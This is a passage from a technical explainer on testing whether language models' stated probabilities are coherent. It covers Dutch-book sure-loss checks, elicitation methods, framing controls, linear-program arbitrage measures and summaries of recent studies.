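An ordinary forecast resembles the boxes only superficially. The onlooker escaped a sure loss because nobody could learn what was in all three boxes, but anybody can learn whether it rained in London, Paris and Madrid. Suppose a model is asked about each pair of these cities in a separate session, and each time gives probability 0.8 to the statement that exactly one of the two will have rain tomorrow. By the next evening, all three tickets can be settled, and whoever bought all three at the model's prices has lost at least 0.40. The same goes for a single event, such as rain in London priced at 0.6 in one session and 0.5 in another, because one fact settles both bets. The tester had to collect the answers separately, but the events can still be checked together.

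It is less clear who has been incoherent, because the sessions could be treated as two people who disagree but are each coherent. Someone who must honor all the prices, such as a company that uses the model to quote odds, bears the loss. Whether the loss also reveals a fault in the model depends on how the sessions differed. If one prompt contained a newer weather report, the two prices rest on different information, and coherence does not require them to match. If only the wording changed, the information was the same and cannot explain the mismatch.

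The argument from separate samples is stronger when the tester measures how often a model answers "yes" than when the tester treats its answers as prices. The event is then the model's answer in a given context, and every session produces a new answer. Frequencies from different sets of sessions can break Boole's conditions without contradiction, just as counts from different draws of balls can. *Some Examples of Contextuality in Physics* (de Barros and Oas, 2015) shows how easily the contradiction disappears. In its example, three statements, X, Y and Z, are observed only two at a time, and the two observed together always have opposite truth values. No joint distribution for three quantities allows this. But if each statement counts as a separate quantity for each statement it is observed with, so that "X observed with Y" differs from "X observed with Z", there are six quantities, and a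 joint distribution exists.

If labelling answers by context were enough, any set of answers would pass, so a useful test must also limit how far the two versions of an answer may differ. Physicists face a similar problem. Budroni, Cabello and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* that, without additional assumptions, no quantum experiment can establish whether a measurement reveals the same property in two contexts. It is harder to justify assuming this for a language model, because the model computes its answer from the whole prompt.

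Some forecasts do resemble the closed boxes, whether or not the questions are asked in separate sessions. A tester might ask for the probability that inflation will exceed 3% next year if the central bank raises its interest rate in March, and for the probability of the same outcome if the bank cuts the rate. Even if the model answers both questions in a single reply, at most one of the two bets can take effect, and a bet that doesn't is refunded.

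## Choosing the questions, the contexts and the way of asking

A tester can prevent many of these ambiguities, but only before collecting answers. The meaning of a failed test depends on which events the tester chooses, how they get a number for each, how they divide the questions among sessions and how the contexts differ.

### Events with known relations

The events should be logically related by construction. For *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) wrote thirty sets of questions about such events, starting from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about public events. Ten sets paired an event with its negation, ten asked about one quantity at six thresholds, and ten worded one event in two ways. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% probability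 that it would close below $140. Any close below $140 is also below $150. So if a ticket pays 1 when its event happens, someone who buys the $150 ticket from the model at 0.80 and sells it the $140 ticket at 0.90 gains at least 0.10.

Such questions are hard to write well. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1. If he resigns, the answer to both may be no, so the two probabilities can coherently add up to less than 1. Another pair treats courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots and "striking them down" as the same event, though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Filbry and colleagues list Qwen-2.5-32B's answers of 70% and 60% to this pair as a violation, but they seem reasonable. It is safer to define each event once, with a cut-off date and a source that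 will settle it, and to form the other questions from that definition by adding "not", "and" or "or".

There must also be enough events for the test to fail. A single probability between 0 and 1 is always coherent. If a model gives rain 0.6 and a late train 0.4, it may coherently give "rain and a late train" anything from 0 to 0.4, so a number picked at random would pass 40% of the time. Adding "rain or a late train, or both" brings in an equation,

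P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

which random numbers would almost never satisfy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for all four of these probabilities.

A different equation splits one event by another:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A).

If the probability of a late train is 0.5 given rain and 0.25 given no rain, and the probability of rain is 0.6, then the overall probability of a late train must be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this equation to medical diagnoses, splitting the probability of each patient's diagnosis by a further fact about the patient. The two sides of the equation typically differed by much more for the language models than for a statistical model trained on the real frequencies.

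### Four ways to get a number

| Way of asking | What it measures | Test it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The number the model writes when asked how likely an event is | Sure-loss test |
| Repeated sampled answers | How often the model answers "yes" | Context test, if each reply answers at least two questions |
| Token probabilities | The chance that the model's next word is "yes" after one exact prompt | Context test, if the tester also reads the second answer after each possible first answer |
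| Choices between bets | The prices at which the model will buy or sell a ticket | Sure-loss test, if the tester asks about both buying and selling |

A stated probability is the nearest thing to de Finetti's price, and it is easy to collect. Its main weakness is that models tend to answer at the ends of the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that if a model starts at 100%, further evidence in favour cannot raise its answer, so the tester cannot tell whether the evidence had any effect. Asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them reduced the share of such extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points in all 15 model configurations tested. In most configurations, though, the averaged answers also responded less to new evidence.

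Asking for several estimates can also make the answers less accurate. In the multi-estimate study, Jhang gave four models probability problems with known solutions. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single number, 7.8 for five estimates without weights and 10.5 for five with weights. Asking the models to do the arithmetic step by step cut the error to 0.8 points. On a second task, the weighted format had a smaller error than the single number, but mainly because of one model. A single number, with decimals allowed, is therefore the better default for a coherence test. The tester can use five estimates as a check if many answers are 0 or 100.

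Sampling a model's answers does not measure the same thing as asking it for a probability. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% but always gives the likelier answer, it will say "yes" every time, and that should not be read as a probability of 1. In a study of consumer demand, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) replaced the probabilities implied by a model's choices with the ones the model stated, and the demand curve changed markedly. One possible explanation it offers is that models cannot put their choice probabilities into words, much as people cannot say exactly how strong their preferences are.

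Sampled answers are still useful because many replies that each answer the same two questions give a joint distribution for that pair. A tester can then check whether the distributions from different contexts are consistent with a single joint distribution over all the questions. Sampled answers are of little use once a model reaches saturation, where it gives almost the same answer every time.

A tester with access to token probabilities can skip the sampling. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Testers usually take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. Because the rescaling guarantees that sum, checking it doesn't test coherence, and the tester has to ask "Will it stay dry?" as a separate question.

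Token probabilities also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score of an answer (the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, so no simple rescaling can convert one set of scores into the other. A tester should therefore report a token probability together with the exact prompt used to measure it.

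Asking a model to choose between bets comes closest to de Finetti's original scheme, but it has the same difficulties. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers from models' actions how probable an event must be before they act on it. This threshold was often higher when the prompt described the action as placing a bet. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and a ticket on either outcome pays 1 if that outcome occurs. If the model buys tickets only at 0.10 or more below its probabilities, it will pay at most 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. A tester who treated these as selling prices too would report a sure loss of 0.20, though the model never agreed to sell at them.

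Stated probabilities would be less interesting if they were unrelated to what models do. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, also knowing the decision would not help predict whether the patient was really ill. Their statistical test rejected this hypothesis for all 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, adding the decision reduced the prediction error only modestly for the stronger models, by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. For strong models, at least on tasks like these, the stated number seems to be a fair but incomplete summary of what guides the decision.

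### Separate sessions or one conversation

Filbry and colleagues put their thirty sets of questions to three models. When they asked each question in a new chat, the answers to more than half of the sets broke the rule of probability being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma-4-31B failed on one set out of thirty. They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next.

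The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output, and any deviation, however small, counted as a violation. Two answers to the same wording could also have differed, so the violation rate for paraphrases means little without a rate for exact repeats. But some of the gaps were large. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not.

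Consistency within one chat is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to get 65% for the complement. This tests whether the model keeps its numbers consistent when it can see them. Separate chats are needed to test whether it would reach consistent numbers independently.

Jhang found a smaller effect of the same kind. The experiment used descriptions of people and subtracted the probability of B, the less likely part, from that of "A and B". For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when each statement had its own call than when one call covered all four. These averages don't show how often a model gave "A and B" a higher probability than B. Jhang also notes that a joint prompt both displays the constraint and puts the answers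 side by side.

A coherence tester should not tell the model that its answers must add up to 100%. For questions with three exclusive options, Jhang compared asking for all three probabilities in one reply with that instruction, in one reply without it, and in separate calls. After rescaling to 100%, the average errors were 8.7, 7.4 and 7.0 points, so the instruction did not help, and the gap between the last two was too small to count as a difference. Rescaling is sensible for someone who wants accurate forecasts, but a coherence tester should test the raw numbers because rescaling erases the fault the test is meant to find.

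Panels may also hide a sensitivity to wording that single questions would reveal. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere, either one place at a time or as a whole list. The main comparison used 50 repeated answers per condition. The lists were more consistent internally but fitted the given points less well. A warning that many curves would fit the data changed the answers considerably when the model took one place at a time, and much less when it filled in a list. This evidence is indirect, because the models estimated heights of curves rather than probabilities of events.

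For sampled yes-or-no answers, the choice is largely forced. Write y₁ and y₂ for a model's answers to two questions. Then

separate sessions: P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) × P(y₂)

one reply: P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ given y₁).

Suppose a model says "yes" half the time to "Will it rain?" and half the time to "Will the train be late?" Pairing answers from separate sessions gives two yeses a quarter of the time, however closely the model connects rain with late trains. Only replies that answer both questions reveal the connection. The context test therefore needs small panels of questions answered together, and these panels must form a cycle, by Vorob'ev's theorem.

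With stated probabilities, the tester can ask each question in a new call or keep the model's earlier answers in the context. It is best to match how people will use the model, so a company that sends each question in a new call should test it that way. If the budget allows, it is worth testing both ways, because a fault that disappears when the earlier answers are in the context needs a different remedy from one that persists.

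### Frames that carry no information

A framing shift is a change in the probability given to an event, caused by a change of context that carries no information about the event. To find one, the tester asks the same question in several frames, or versions of the context. The hard part is making sure the differences between frames carry no information about the event.

Jhang introduced a new fact with "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the hearsay version moved the models' probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Hearsay is weaker evidence than knowledge, so a sensible person would discount it too, and the difference should not be called a framing shift.

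Paraphrases are the most natural frames, but they must match in meaning, which is easy to get wrong, as "block" and "strike down" show. Changing the order of the material keeps every word, but a reader may reasonably take the first item as the most important unless the prompt says that the order is arbitrary. Lei and Cooper found that models given the same observations in different orders could make different final predictions, while the order never changed the final predictions of a standard statistical method.

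Another option is to add an irrelevant note. As a control for their warning about curves, Lei and Cooper used a warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food. It had little effect, so the warning about curves had not worked merely by adding a sentence. But a note this remote from the topic is a weak test, because most framing effects that matter in practice involve words that seem relevant.

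The coin-toss control allows a note to sound relevant without being evidence. The tester tells the model that a coin toss chose the note, for example that the form's heading is RAIN because the coin came up heads and would otherwise have been DRY. Since the coin lands the same way whatever the weather will be, the heading RAIN has probability ½ if it is going to rain and ½ if it is not. By Bayes' rule,

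P(rain given heading) / P(no rain given heading) = (½ ÷ ½) × P(rain) / P(no rain),

so the odds of rain should not change at all.

The randomness has to cover every claim in the note. If a coin picks between two true weather station reports, the chosen report is still evidence because it is true. A heading, a pre-ticked box or an arbitrary number avoids this problem because it contains no claim about the weather. The tester should also actually toss the coin, or have a program do it, so that the prompt is truthful.

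Random notes can still have a large effect. In one of the multi-estimate experiments, Jhang showed models a number 1.5 times too high or too low before asking for a factual quantity, and told them that a random-number generator had produced it. The effect was measured as

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)],

which is 0 if the model ignores the numbers and 1 if its estimates move in full proportion to them. When asked for a single estimate, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.946 and the larger gpt-oss-120b only 0.039.

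In another experiment, the models judged which of two options would suit a person better, after a random draw had labelled one of them as the current arrangement or the default. None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of these labels, though, as Jhang notes, this does not prove there was none. The same experiment included advice from someone who had studied the person's circumstances, which moved the answers by more than 5 points in every configuration. This check is worth copying, because if neither the random label nor the real advice changes the answers, the model may be ignoring any added information.

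### Repeats and the decision rule

Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Yamin and colleagues asked each question five times and also asked it with an added statement that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding the statement changed the probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed substantially more, so it is the only one of the three models for which the wording clearly made a difference.

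The number of repeats a test needs depends on the kind of answer. If answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages of two frames with n repeats each has a standard error of s√(2/n). For stated probabilities with a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 repeats per frame give a standard error of 1 point. Yes-or-no answers that are "yes" about half the time have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standard error is 10 points with 50 repeats per frame and still 3.5 points with 400. Repeating a question also gives information only about that question, so adding questions does more than adding repeats to support a general conclusion about a model.

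The tester should also randomise the order of the calls. If all the calls for one frame run on Monday and those for another on Tuesday, a change to the provider's system in between would look like an effect of the frame. For yes-or-no answers, the tester should also vary which option comes first and which label each one has, because some models favour a label or a position.

Finally, the tester should write down the decision rule before the main run, because someone free to try many frames and publish one can find a framing shift in almost any model. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh lay out a grid of 2,592 combinations of model, persona, framing and similar choices, most of which researchers never report.

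A good rule sets the smallest effect that matters as well as a significance level. Jhang published 45 tests in advance, with thresholds such as 5 percentage points. Twelve were significant, but one of these failed when Jhang filled in the missing answers with the least favourable possible values. Of the remaining eleven, only one had an effect clearly larger than its threshold.

### A design for one question

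Suppose the question is whether it will rain in London tomorrow, and the tester wants to know whether the model's probabilities are incoherent, shift with framing, or both.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Event A | The Heathrow weather station records at least 0.2 mm of rain between midnight and midnight tomorrow |
| Event B | The 8.15 train arrives more than five minutes late or not at all |
| Questions | A; not A ("less than 0.2 mm"); B; A and B; A or B or both |
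| Frame 1 | No heading |
| Frame 2 | "We tossed a coin to choose this form's heading. It is RAIN." |
| Frame 3 | "We tossed a coin to choose this form's heading. It is DRY." |
| Background | The same noon weather forecast in every prompt, and no web search |
| Answer | One number from 0 to 100, decimals allowed |
| Main run | A new session for each question: 5 questions × 3 frames × 50 repeats = 750 calls |
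| Comparison run | All five questions in one reply, in random order: 3 frames × 50 repeats = 150 calls |
| Check that the model reads notes | Question A with a later, wetter forecast added: 50 calls |
| Order | A program shuffles all 950 calls; frames 2 and 3 come in pairs, and a coin toss decides which call of each pair says RAIN |
| Unusable answers | One retry, then 0 or 100, whichever makes a finding less likely |

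The main framing comparison is the average answer to A under RAIN minus the average under DRY. The tester uses Frame 1 to check whether having any heading makes a difference. The tester also makes four coherence comparisons within each frame: whether the answers to A and not A add up to 100, whether the answers to A and B add up to the same total as those to "A and B" and "A or B", whether "A and B" exceeds A, and whether "A and B" exceeds B. With three frames, there are twelve coherence comparisons and one framing comparison. Each uses a 99.6% interval to keep the overall risk of a false alarm to about 5%. The tester reports a fault only if the whole interval lies more than 5 points beyond what coherence or the absence of a framing shift allows.

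If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the framing comparison extends about 2.9 points on either side of the measured difference. The rule would then almost always detect a shift of 10 points but almost never detect a shift of 6. To detect a 6-point shift reliably, the tester would need about 1,200 repeats of question A under each heading.

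## Checking stated probabilities for a sure loss

After collecting the answers, the tester can look for a set of bets that is certain to lose the model money at its own prices. A computer can search all possible bets at once and return the *arbitrage profit*, the largest gain a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. By the coherence theorem, this profit is zero exactly when some joint distribution fits the answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turned the search into a test for language models, using forecasts of share prices.

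### From answers to a linear program

Suppose that a model answers the five questions about the rain and the 8.15 train like this:

| Event | Stated probability | Rain, late | Rain, on time | Dry, late | Dry, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not A | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: train late | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B or both | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

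The last four columns are the *atoms*, the most specific outcomes that the events distinguish. To find them, the tester writes out every way of marking the events true or false and crosses out the impossible ones. There are 32 ways to mark five events, but only four are possible here, because the truth values of A and B determine those of the other three. The ones and zeros form the *incidence matrix* M, in which Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in atom j and 0 otherwise.

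A bettor picks a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets from the model and negative to sell them to it. If pᵢ is the model's price, the bettor gains Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in atom j. The arbitrage profit is the best result that the bettor can guarantee:

profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The stake is the amount a ticket pays out, not its price. If the total stake had no limit, a bettor with any sure gain could multiply that gain indefinitely. The bettor may also stake nothing, so the profit is never negative.

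To solve this, the tester adds a variable v for the guaranteed gain and writes each stake as the amount bought minus the amount sold, bᵢ = bᵢ⁺ − bᵢ⁻. The task is then to make v as large as possible subject to

Σᵢ (bᵢ⁺ − bᵢ⁻)(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ v for every atom j,

Σᵢ (bᵢ⁺ + bᵢ⁻) ≤ 1, with every bᵢ⁺ and bᵢ⁻ at least 0.

The unknowns are only ever added together or multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a *linear program*, and free software will solve it.

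For the answers in the table, the profit is 0.035. The bettor buys a ticket on B for 0.40 and sells the model tickets on "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" for 1.54 in total, which leaves 1.14 in hand. When the tickets are due, the bettor owes exactly 1 in every case:

| | Rain, late | Rain, on time | Dry, late | Dry, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor collects on B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bettor pays on the three tickets sold | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
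| Difference | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sure gain is 0.14 on four tickets, or 0.035 per unit staked.

Called-off bets fit into the same program. If the model's price for "B given A" is q, the bettor gains 1 − q per ticket in the atoms where both occur, −q where A occurs without B, and 0 where A does not occur. These values replace Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ in the row for that bet. In the earlier example, with rain at 0.6, a late train given rain at 0.5, and both together at 0.4, the bets gained 0.10 on two and a half tickets, a profit of 0.04 per ticket.

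### The nearest coherent numbers

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Taking the dual here shows that the arbitrage profit is also a distance. The three-step derivation assumes that there are no called-off bets.

Start with any joint distribution, giving probability πⱼ to atom j. Event i then has probability (Mπ)ᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ, and the bettor's average gain is Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ). This average cannot be lower than the gain in the worst atom, and it equals that gain if π puts all its probability there. The worst case is therefore the smallest average that any π can produce:

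profit = max over b of [min over π of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ)].

Next, swap the two operations. The minimax theorem allows this because the expression is linear in b and in π, and because each ranges over a closed, bounded set without dents or holes. So

profit = min over π of [max over b of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ)].

Finally, fix π and ask what the bettor should do. With one unit to stake, the bettor does best to put all of it on the event with the largest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ, buying if the model's price is too low and selling if it is too high. The average gain is then the size of that gap, which leaves

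profit = min over π of [max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|].

Each coherent set has a largest gap from the stated numbers, and the profit is the smallest of these gaps. For the rain and the train, one closest set is 0.595, 0.405, 0.435, 0.265 and 0.765, in the order of the table. Its first number differs from the model's by 0.025 and the others by 0.035. A reader can check the software's result by hand, because the bets guarantee a profit of at least 0.035 and the coherent set rules out a larger one.

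Andrews and Sarkar's published example is simpler. They asked a model about a share's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a value from −1 up to 0, 0.3833 to a value from 0 up to 1, and 0.8167 to a value from −1 up to 1. The last range combines the first two, so its probability should equal their sum, 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.0111. The dual gives the same figure. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. The model had answered 14 questions about this share, but the best bets used only these three.

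With called-off bets, the gap for "B given A" becomes P(A) times the difference between the coherent conditional probability and the stated one, so the profit is no longer exactly a distance between probabilities. An absurd answer about what would follow a very unlikely event adds little to the profit, because the bet will almost certainly be called off. A tester who cares about such answers should also look at the conditional probabilities directly.

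### The range of coherent values for a further event

De Finetti used the same constraints to answer a different question. If someone has stated coherent probabilities for some events, what may they coherently say about another? His answer is known as the fundamental theorem of prevision, "prevision" being his word for a fair price. Let Fⱼ be 1 if the further event occurs in atom j and 0 otherwise, after splitting any atom in which it might or might not occur. Then find the smallest and the largest value of

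Σⱼ Fⱼπⱼ, subject to Mπ = p, Σⱼ πⱼ = 1 and every πⱼ ≥ 0.

Any number from the smallest to the largest is coherent, because a mixture of two joint distributions that fit the earlier answers also fits them. Any number outside this range exposes the person to a sure loss. If the earlier answers are incoherent, no π satisfies the constraints, so the range is empty.

In the earlier example of three cities, the model gave 0.8 to the statement that exactly one of London and Paris will have rain, and 0.8 to the same statement about Paris and Madrid. Given those two answers, the program returns a range from 0 to 0.4 for London and Madrid, but the model again answered 0.8. The sure loss on the three tickets is 0.40, or about 0.133 per unit staked.

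The width of the range also helps a tester choose what to ask next, because random answers rarely fall within a narrow one.

### More events, more atoms

Each event with no logical connection to the others doubles the number of atoms, so 10 unrelated events have 1,024 atoms and 30 have more than a billion. Connected events have far fewer. For example, six thresholds for the same share price give seven atoms instead of 64, and all 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's questions about one day need only four. When they extended the forecast to h days with four ranges a day, there were 4ʰ atoms, or 256 for four days. The size of the program is therefore rarely a problem for small panels of related questions.

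Adding an event can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new event and place the old bets. In the dual problem, the new event adds a gap that might be the largest. A model that answered 100 questions will therefore tend to look worse than one that answered 10, even if its individual answers are just as good. Testers should compare models only on the same events.

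The profit also reflects only the most profitable fault, not how common faults are. If a panel has two unrelated groups of questions, its profit is the larger of the two groups' profits, not their sum. One badly mispriced pair among 50 good ones gives the same profit as that pair alone. It is better to run the program on many small panels and report the average profit and the share of panels whose profit exceeds some threshold.

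### Checks of single rules

Most studies check one rule of probability at a time. A broken rule is a sure loss too, and the size of the discrepancy, e, can be converted into a gain per unit staked by dividing it by the number of tickets involved:

| Rule | Tickets | Sure gain per unit staked |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 2 | e/2 |
| P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 2 | e/2 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 3 | e/3 |
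| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 4 | e/4 |
| The probabilities of n exclusive and exhaustive options add up to 1 | n | e/n |
| P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 2 + P(B given A) | e/(2 + P(B given A)) |
| P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) | 3 + \|P(B given A) − P(B given not A)\| | e divided by the number of tickets |

In the rain and train example, the answers to A and "not A" add up to 1.06, which gives a sure loss of 0.03. The four-term rule is off by 0.08, which gives a sure loss of 0.02. The program found a larger sure loss, 0.035, by using the answer to "not A" in place of the answer to A in the four-term rule. This combination follows from the usual rules but isn't normally listed among them.

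In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) gives the general reason for preferring the global test. De Finetti's condition is necessary and sufficient, so a program covering all the answers tests everything coherence requires of them, whereas a list of rules may leave something out. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, including every rule in the table except the general one for n options. None of the ten connects the three statements about the cities, though together those statements expose the model to a sure loss of 0.133 per unit staked.

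Testing single rules can still show what kind of mistake a model makes. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, an early study, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half on the English weather and half on politics. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). This expression has two positive and two negative terms, and it averaged close to zero. Expressions with one more positive term than negative terms came out too high, and those with two more were about twice as far above zero. People's judgments show the same pattern.

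A pull toward the middle of the scale would produce it. In one of the psychological models that Zhu and Griffiths consider, the judge imagines N cases, in which the event occurs with its underlying probability θ, and blends the result with a prior of strength β. The average report is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose that the underlying probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.1 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B". The reports are then 0.58, 0.18 and 0.66, and the first two add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 too much. However, the reports for A and "not A" still add up to 1, and the rule with four terms still holds, because the same 0.1 appears twice on each side. (Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival model, based on random errors in the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern.)

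A tester who checks only complements can therefore miss a fault that affects every answer. In an extreme case, a model that assigns a probability of 50% to everything passes the checks on complements, paraphrases and the law of total probability, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The three-term rule for "A or B" would expose the fault.

### Rules as a guide to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence could stand in for accuracy before outcomes are known. They generated sets of related questions from prediction markets and news articles and asked language models each question separately. They then compared the models' violations of the probability rules with their Brier scores, the average squared error once the events had resolved. For most models they used 500 sets per rule. Answers from o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's better reasoning models, broke the complement rule by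 more than the allowed margin in 58% of the market sets and the conjunction rule in 24%.

Violations of some rules correlated with accuracy much more closely than violations of others. For the multiplication rule, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for complements. These figures compare a small number of forecasters from 2024, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's answers to satisfy particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. A low violation rate is evidence of a good forecaster only if nobody has tuned the model to achieve it.

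Their measure of profit differs from the linear program's. The bettor trades with an automated market maker, which raises an event's price as the bettor buys. If the model gives p to A and q to "not A", the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For the answers 0.5 and 0.6, the logarithmic measure is about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues chose as their threshold for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10 and the linear program gives 0.05 for each. The logarithmic measure is higher for the second pair because 0.89 for A means odds of about 8 to 1 on A, while 0.01 for "not A" means odds of 99 to 1. This measure is better for rare events, but for most other purposes the linear measure is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the answers.

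### Recent results on labels and hidden causes

More recent tests show that a model can pass the simplest checks and fail slightly harder ones. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, Jev was asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. The sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, and its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14. In units of profit, these errors are about 0.032 and 0.047, so the three-label error is somewhat larger, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

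Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and obtained its probabilities in two ways. The probabilities of "X" and "not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.122 for stated probabilities and 0.293 for token probabilities. The two methods also erred in opposite directions. By token probabilities, the model rejected both "X" and "not X" in 196 of 480 pairs, but when it stated probabilities, it was more likely to accept both. The model's measured coherence therefore depends partly on how it is asked. Li and colleagues also report figures from Jevify, a public audit with 4,749 families of related questions. It measured a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special tuning.

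Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found larger discrepancies by asking Jev to sort 2,500 short texts into broad categories and, separately, into specific ones. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the specific categories inside it. Joy measured the mismatch by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two answers agree. The average mismatch ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 across three datasets for Jev, and from 0.424 to 0.689 for an open model called Laya.

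These numbers probably overstate the incoherence, because the question about broad categories did not say what each one contained. For a request for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave probability 1 to the specific label "pay bill" but favoured "utility" as the broad category. The dataset puts "pay bill" under "banking", but someone who did not know this could coherently give both answers. The atoms were wrong for that reader, and no calculation can correct for that. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the three labels in every question.

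*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether models' stated probabilities obey the law of total probability when one of the events is a hidden fact that the model has to infer. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. The correct probability is 0.307 that the plant will close and 0.258 that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These values satisfy the law, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in a separate call.

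The models' probabilities for the hidden fact nearly always added up to 1, but several models failed the full test. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than 2 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.37. The gaps were close to zero in the simpler problems when the prompt supplied every number. On claims with several parts, some models had sizeable gaps even with every number given, and all seven had their largest gaps when the prompt described reliability only in words. Models that wrote longer chains of reasoning were no more coherent than the others, and a given model was no more coherent when the wording of a question led it to reason for longer.

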